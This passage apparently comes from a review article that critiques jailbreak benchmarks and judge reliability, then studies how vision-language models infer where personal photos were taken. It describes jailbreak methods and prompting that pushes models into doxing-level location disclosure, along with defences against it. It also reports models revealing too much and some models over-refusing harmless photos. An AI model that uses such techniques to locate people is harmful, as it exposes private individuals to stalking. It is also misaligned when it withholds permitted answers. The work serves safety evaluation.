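that is, when the judge would reach the same verdict without seeing the picture. For JailBreakV-28K's plain queries, Llama Guard 3 Vision marked 65.36% of the text-image pairs as unsafe, and 65.00% were unsafe both as a pair and as text alone. The picture changed the verdict in about one case in 270. The same figures show that the judge found nothing unsafe in about a third of these supposedly harmful queries, perhaps because the set includes milder topics such as health advice.

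A developer can therefore do well on the benchmark without teaching a model anything about images. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety examples, its rate of safe answers to the jailbreaks rose from 42.9% to 93.2%. The same kind of training with text and images reached only 66.1%, although a more elaborate multimodal method reached 96.1%. On their own benchmark of 2,241 image-text pairs, where the text is harmless and the danger is only in the picture, text-only training did worse than multimodal training.

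Luo and colleagues built JailBreakV-28K to measure whether text jailbreaks transfer, so it had to include harmful text. They come close to concluding themselves that the picture is redundant in the text cases. The leakage check also covered only the plain queries, not the 8,000 image cases, some of which move the request into the picture. However, the criticism does count against using the overall score as a measure of multimodal safety, because text cases make up five sevenths of it.

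### How far to trust the judge

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic judges with people. Five human labellers rated answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak, giving 1,361 answers, each with a median human score between 0 and 1. A judge's bias was the average of its score minus the human score. Searching for refusal phrases had a bias of +0.48, and three judges that prompt a language model to assess harm had biases between +0.15 and +0.23. The HarmBench classifier was almost unbiased at +0.01.

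Part of the reason is that many jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as less cautious. It stops refusing but produces something vague or wrong, and a judge that looks only for refusals counts that as a success. StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built, therefore scores quality too:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 1 or 0 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no specific or convincing content.

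The choice of judge can reverse a conclusion about whether an attack works. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that translating requests into rarely used languages had a 96.0% success rate when they judged answers by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a model judged them using StrongREJECT's criteria. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers they examined, Vicuna had just translated the request back into English. Persuasion attacks had the highest success rate under the StrongREJECT criteria, at 52.7%, but their rate was 6.7% under a fine-tuned classifier. Persuasion makes up about 7% of the text jailbreaks that passed JailBreakV-28K's filter, and a different judge might have let through a different mixture.

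Souly and colleagues didn't test Llama Guard as a judge, so their finding doesn't show that JailBreakV-28K's scores are too high. Two other papers did test it. *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that it agreed with human labels 72.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for Llama Guard 2. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) found that Llama Guard agreed with the human majority on 81 of 100 answers, marking 11% of the harmless ones as harmful and missing 30% of the harmful ones.

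Those last two error rates suggest that the benchmark could even understate the problem. If a judge wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of harmless answers and misses a share $\beta$ of harmful ones, a measured rate $q$ corresponds to a true rate of

$$p=\frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

With $\alpha=0.11$ and $\beta=0.30$, the measured 56.5% for text cases becomes about 77%, and the 13.1% for image cases becomes about 4%. These figures are only illustrative, since 100 answers are a small sample and the error rates may differ for the benchmark's own attacks. The 77% is probably too high, because Llama Guard helped select the text jailbreaks.

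Researchers disagree about how reliable automatic judges are in general. *GuidedBench* (2025) reports that three language models judging 700 answers agreed with two expert annotators between 88.5% and 97.1% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, on 6,442 human-verified answers, judges did only slightly better than chance on average and overstated attack success. High agreement is easier to reach when most answers are clear-cut, which may explain some of the difference.

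The best argument for using Llama Guard is that human labelling is expensive. Running 28,000 cases on ten models produces 280,000 answers. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have people label 1,361 answers, and at that price, labelling all 280,000 would have cost more than $500,000. But labelling a random 500 of them would cost under $1,000 and would provide an estimate of Llama Guard's error rates on the attacks and models that Luo and colleagues used.

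## How well models infer where a photo was taken

The requests in Luo's work on location usually look harmless, unlike those in JailBreakV-28K. Someone shows a model a photo and asks where it was taken. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first studied this in April 2025, in *Doxing via the Lens*. (Doxing means exposing someone's private details, such as a home address.) They tested o3, which OpenAI released that month. It reasons before it answers and can zoom in on images and search the web. They gave it 50 Google Street View images of people outside private homes. Its guesses fell within a mile of the true location for 60% of the images and within five miles for 84%.

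Those figures probably overstate how well o3 locates photos. The researchers worded the question in four ways and kept the answer with the "highest precision". That seems to mean the answer closest to the true location, which a real attacker couldn't have picked out. The version that appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026 has a larger set of new photos, more models and a human comparison group.

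### The risk levels and the photos

Luo and colleagues classify a photo by whether it shows a private space, meaning a home or the area right beside it, and whether its main subject is a single identifiable person. Level 1 photos show such a person in a public place. Level 2 photos show a private space with nobody as the main subject. Level 3 photos show such a person in a private space, as in a selfie outside one's own house.

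Their dataset, DoxBench, has 500 photos from six regions of California. The researchers took the photos on iPhones, posed in the staged scenes, and used the phones' GPS coordinates as the correct answers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who reused the dataset in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, report 128 photos at Level 1, 187 at Level 2 and 140 at Level 3, plus 50 extra harmless photos without people. The remaining 45 of the 500 show their location mainly in a reflection. This group was inspired by a Japanese case in which a stalker found a singer's address from a reflection in her eyes. On the reflection photos, o3 had a median error of 4.7 km.

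The researchers asked each model a plain question about where each photo was taken and required a full address in reply. The verifiable response rate (VRR) is the share of photos for which a model gave an address that the researchers could check. They converted each address to coordinates and measured its distance from the true location.

The researchers also counted how often a guess fell within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres) of the true location. California's privacy law, the CCPA, uses that radius to define "precise geolocation", which it treats as sensitive personal information. The definition covers location data derived from a device, so a model's guess from a photo may not legally qualify. The distance is still a reasonable threshold because it narrows a search to a few streets.

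### How GLARE combines answering and accuracy

A model that answers rarely but accurately is hard to compare with one that always guesses. Luo and colleagues therefore combine how often a model answers and how accurate it is into one score, GLARE (Geolocation Leakage and Risk Estimate), which estimates in bits how much information a model's responses give about the true location. Each bit halves the area an attacker has to search.

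Let $R$ be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it does not. The attacker starts out knowing only that the photo comes from somewhere on the Earth's land, which has an area of $A_0=1.48\times10^8$ square kilometres. An answer shrinks this to a disc whose radius is the geometric mean of the median error $d_{50}$ and the mean error $\bar d$, so its area is $\pi d_{50}\bar d$. The score is

$$\mathrm{GLARE}=H(R)+\mathrm{VRR}\cdot\log_2\!\left(\frac{A_0}{\pi\,d_{50}\,\bar d}\right),$$

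$$H(R)=-\mathrm{VRR}\log_2\mathrm{VRR}-(1-\mathrm{VRR})\log_2(1-\mathrm{VRR}).$$

With one guess per photo, GPT-5 had a VRR of 78.41%, a median error of 4.35 km and a mean error of 11.26 km. The disc covers about 154 square kilometres, roughly one part in 962,000 of the Earth's land, or 19.88 bits. Multiplying this by the VRR gives 15.58 bits, and adding 0.75 for $H(R)$ gives 16.34 bits. The paper multiplies its scores by 100 but still labels them as bits, so the published score is about 1,634.

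Much of that total comes from broad geography. California has about 400,000 square kilometres of land, and narrowing the search from the whole world to an area of that size accounts for about 8.5 bits. The $H(R)$ term can also inflate the total. It is the most that the act of answering could reveal about the location, but a model that chose at random whether to answer would get the same credit even though its choice revealed nothing. The term can add at most one bit, or 100 points on the published scale. The researchers also removed outliers from the errors, so a model's worst guesses do not count fully against it.

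### Whether most models beat non-experts

*Doxing via the Lens* states in its abstract that most of the 13 models outperform non-expert humans. The humans were 268 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, according to conference slides by co-author Lu (2026). The 13 entries cover 11 models, because the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 with and without reasoning. These are the results with one guess per photo.

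| Model | Reasoning | VRR (%) | Median error (km) | Mean error (km) | Within 1,850 feet (%) | GLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 84.5 | 4.63 | 14.75 | 19.73 | 1,702 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 83.5 | 6.07 | 15.24 | 13.84 | 1,647 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 78.4 | 4.35 | 11.26 | 17.40 | 1,634 |
| o3 | Yes | 80.8 | 5.46 | 13.56 | 14.73 | 1,629 |
| **Non-expert humans** | – | 99.1 | 37.22 | 140.08 | 6.01 | 1,310 |
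| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 88.8 | 30.86 | 166.61 | 7.49 | 1,219 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 53.8 | 7.04 | 15.64 | 12.05 | 1,106 |
| QvQ-Max | Yes | 66.7 | 24.02 | 121.06 | 9.25 | 1,025 |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 34.4 | 26.32 | 129.16 | 3.52 | 566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 23.4 | 9.62 | 92.68 | 4.85 | 445 |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 24.0 | 30.04 | 145.06 | 5.29 | 401 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.0 | 0.40 | 2.01 | 6.03 | 390 |
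| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 15.6 | 3.36 | 108.52 | 4.85 | 328 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 9.5 | 1.00 | 4.80 | 3.30 | 265 |

The best models clearly beat the workers. GPT-5 guessed within the legal distance of 1,850 feet almost three times as often as the workers did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than three times as often. Eight of the 13 models beat the workers on this measure, though GPT-4o's lead of 6.03% to 6.01% is effectively a tie. Only four had a higher GLARE score than the workers. With three guesses, 11 models beat the workers' accuracy and six beat their GLARE score, but the paper gives only one set of human results, so it isn't clear whether the workers also had three guesses.

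The two measures disagree mainly because declining to answer lowers GLARE sharply. When GPT-4o answered, its median error was 0.40 km and each answer was worth about 25.8 bits, compared with 13.1 for a worker's answer. But it answered only 13% of the time, so its GLARE score was 3.9 bits. Someone whose photo it gave an answer for would be far more exposed than that score suggests. GPT-4o may also have answered only for the easy photos, in which case it would be less accurate on the rest.

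Luo and colleagues leave the two Claude models out of the reasoning models' average for GLARE because those models seldom answered. The other five reasoning models average about 1,419, above the human score. Including the Claude models lowers the average to about 1,098, below the human score. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring what models can do, but not for measuring how much models reveal in ordinary use.

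Models were easily prompted to answer when they had not done so at first. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to work through the visual clues first, it answered 73.8% of the photos it had previously left unanswered, and 11.6% of its results for those photos fell within the legal distance. Claude Opus 4 answered 94.0% of its previously unanswered photos, with 3.9% within that distance. A low GLARE score without such prompting is therefore weak evidence that a model protects people from a persistent user.

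Even the strongest models were much better at finding the right city than the right street. When o3 answered, it named the correct metropolitan area 99% of the time, but it identified the correct census block, roughly a street-level unit, for only 34 photos.

### Why the models succeed

Luo and colleagues propose two causes. One is that the models reason by combining visual clues, such as street signs and building styles, with world knowledge. Three human reviewers found this pattern in 98% of the reasoning samples they checked, but this is weak evidence because a photo offers little else to reason from. Prompting models to examine the clues also made them more accurate, which is better evidence. On photos that GPT-4.1 had already answered, this prompting raised the share of guesses within the legal distance from 17.4% to 20.6%.

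Models don't seem to need special training in reasoning to infer where a photo was taken. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, but it scored slightly higher on GLARE than GPT-5 and o3. Both Claude models scored lower with reasoning turned on because they answered less often.

The other proposed cause is that the models have no mechanism to stop them from using sensitive clues. To find out which clues they used, Luo and colleagues built ClueMiner, which sorts clues into categories and resembles AGrail's memory of safety checks. For each new response, o4-mini compares the clues with a stored list of categories, then adds a category, merges or rewords existing ones, or leaves the list unchanged. The researchers fed it 596 responses from o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all for Level 2 and Level 3 photos where the model had identified the right metropolitan area. The list stopped changing after the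 552nd response, with 102 categories. Only 44 responses remained, so more varied photos might well have produced further categories.

The ten most common categories of clue include architecture, vegetation and road layout, but also licence plates, street signs, house numbers and the design of rubbish bins. So the models mention sensitive clues when they succeed, but this doesn't show how much each clue helped, because ClueMiner had no failed guesses for comparison. The results also don't show that every model lacks a safeguard, since the three models analysed did not include the Claude models, which seldom answered.

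Luo and colleagues also present GeoMiner, an attack framework that improved several models' guesses. This suggests that simply asking a model where a photo was taken understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Photos from other places

Models are less likely to have seen DoxBench's photos in training than images from the web. But Luo and colleagues chose and staged the scenes knowing what they wanted to test, so the photos may contain more or fewer clues than people's real posts. They also left out private interiors for legal and ethical reasons. They acknowledge that they took the photos in California with iPhones for practical reasons and that the legal threshold may not apply elsewhere.

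To check whether the results hold elsewhere, Luo and colleagues tested four of the models and a version of o3 with web search on 50 Street View images from several US cities, all at Level 3. The images fit the description of the April 2025 set, but this time the researchers paired each image with one randomly chosen wording of the question. On average, 19.6% of guesses fell within 1,850 feet, and the researchers conclude that the models reveal even more outside the California set.

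Most of that increase comes from web search. o3 placed 34% of the images within the legal distance with search, compared with 16% without. The four models without search averaged 16.0%, the same as on DoxBench, but their GLARE scores rose, largely because o3, GPT-5 and Gemini gave an answer for almost every image. The check is therefore good evidence that accuracy doesn't depend on the photos being from California, but it covers only 50 images and no country other than the United States.

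Shi, Xiao and colleagues (October 2026) criticise DoxBench for covering only California. *Not Where You Think*, their paper, tests models on 525 outdoor photos from six world regions, 97 of them from DoxBench. The researchers excluded photos of famous landmarks and photos that directly gave away the location. Using a structured attack with web search, Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within 1 km of their true location and 58.5% within 25 km. GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% within 1 km and 48.4% within 25 km using the same attack, but only 7.6% within 1 km when simply asked for the location.

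These figures are not comparable with DoxBench's, because 1 km is a looser standard than 1,850 feet and the attack is stronger than simply asking the model for the location. But they show that the problem is worldwide. The attack cost less than 20 cents per photo. Both models are cheap, so the best current models may well locate photos more accurately.

Shi and colleagues also compared the clues behind close and rough guesses, which ClueMiner's list doesn't separate. Signs appeared in the reasoning for 69.2% of the photos that Gemini placed within 1 km, and small pieces of street infrastructure for 65.7%. The rougher guesses relied mostly on the type of environment, plants and climate. This difference matters for defence because signs are much easier to edit than the climate shown in a photo.

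### Why the defences fall short

Luo and colleagues tried five defences. Llama Guard 4, a later version of the classifier that judged JailBreakV-28K, labelled every photo and question as safe. Instructing the model to refuse risky photos worked better but was hard to calibrate. The instruction cut o3's VRR from 88% to zero on Level 3 photos, but also from 100% to 32% on harmless ones. With the same instruction, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of the harmless photos but also 54% of those at Level 3. An attacker using a model through its API could also leave the instruction out.

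Random (Gaussian) noise gave uneven protection. At a moderate level, it made o3 less accurate on Level 2 and Level 3 photos but raised its GLARE score at Level 1. o3 sometimes misread a sign in the noisy image and guessed wrong, then partly recovered at higher noise levels because it ignored the text and used other clues. It recognised distinctive landmarks even under the heaviest noise. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, found similar problems when they retested eight models on the DoxBench photos. Noise lowered GPT-5's city-level accuracy only slightly, from 32.2% to 30.6%, and raised o3's from 28.6% to 32.6%.

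Luo and colleagues also tried adding noise calculated to make a model refuse. None of the guesses then fell within the legal distance, compared with an average of 46.7% without the noise. The researchers still judge the protection weak because the models kept answering 60% to 80% of the time. That seems too harsh, since the median errors were now 37 km or more and a wrong address reveals little. The noise also left o3 and Gemini unable to read signs or count objects in the picture, which is a better objection. The test used only five images.

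Blurring the clues by hand worked better than the paper's description, "limited effectiveness," suggests. Across three models, the average share of guesses within the legal distance fell from 37.5% to 10.6%. But Gemini still placed 25% of the blurred photos within that distance, and whoever does the blurring has to know which details matter. When Xu and colleagues removed a Tiffany & Co. shopfront from a photo, the model still placed the photo in Columbus, Ohio, using the rest of the scene. After they added a false plaque instead, the model changed its guess to Florida.

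Newer defences against location inference replace clues in a photo as well as removing them. Xu and colleagues' GeoCloak lowered GPT-5's city-level accuracy to 9.5%. Shi and colleagues' GeoShift picks a plausible false location and edits a few small details to match it. It cut the share of photos placed within 1 km of their true location from 17.0% to 2.5% for GPT-5-mini and from 25.7% to 3.8% for Gemini-3-Flash, and raised Gemini's median error from 9 km to 1,156 km. Removing the clues without replacing them lowered GPT-5-mini's share only to 10.9%.

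GeoShift has weaknesses too. In 65% of the cases where it failed, the attacking model detected that the clues conflicted and rejected the false ones. With three guesses, GPT-5-mini placed at least one within 25 km of the true location for 27.1% of the protected photos, compared with 9.1% for a single guess. The edits also make the picture inaccurate. In one example, GeoShift changed a ship's name and replaced an American flag with an Australian one. Many people would not accept such changes in a photo of their own trip. GeoShift also can't protect photos that are already public.

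### When a model should give a location

Most of these defences treat a correct location as a failure, but a tourist asking about a landmark has a good reason to want one. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, ICLR 2026) starts from contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. The researchers collected 1,200 photos from public datasets, and human annotators decided whether a model should give the exact location, give only the city or country, or decline. Two annotators labelled 200 photos separately and largely agreed (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). Their agreement partly reflects the detailed guidelines they followed, which told them, for example, to protect protesters and children. The annotators also had to infer what the photographer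 wanted.

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models. With a simple question, the best of them, o3, matched the human decision only 49.7% of the time. GPT-5 revealed too much for 47.6% of the photos and too little for 7.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as accurate as o3, at 49.3%, but unlike GPT-5 it revealed too little (39.2% of the photos) more often than too much (11.5%). When Claude withholds a location, GLARE counts this only as reduced risk, while this test often counts it as unhelpful.

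Step-by-step questioning made most models less careful. When questioned this way, o3 gave an exact location for 97.2% of the photos where annotators judged that the owner had not meant to share one. Yang and colleagues showed five models a few similar photos with the right decision for each, and all five improved.

Yang and colleagues criticise DoxBench for using a single task and not modelling context. The criticism is only partly fair, because the benchmark's three risk levels depend on what the photo shows. But the levels don't specify how much a model should reveal, so Chen, Cheng and their co-authors, who include Yang and Mendes, set their own limits. Models should name at most a city for Level 1 photos and at most a continent or broad region for Levels 2 and 3, but could give a precise answer for harmless photos. The researchers then adjusted the internal activity of four small open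 models to steer them toward the right amount of detail.

The steering raised accuracy on DoxBench in all four models, and the best rose from 20.8% to 44.0%. However, the correct response to 65 of the 101 test photos was to withhold the location, so a model that always refused would have scored 64%. DoxBench is a useful source of risky photos, but it has too few harmless ones to show whether a model gives the location when appropriate and withholds it otherwise.
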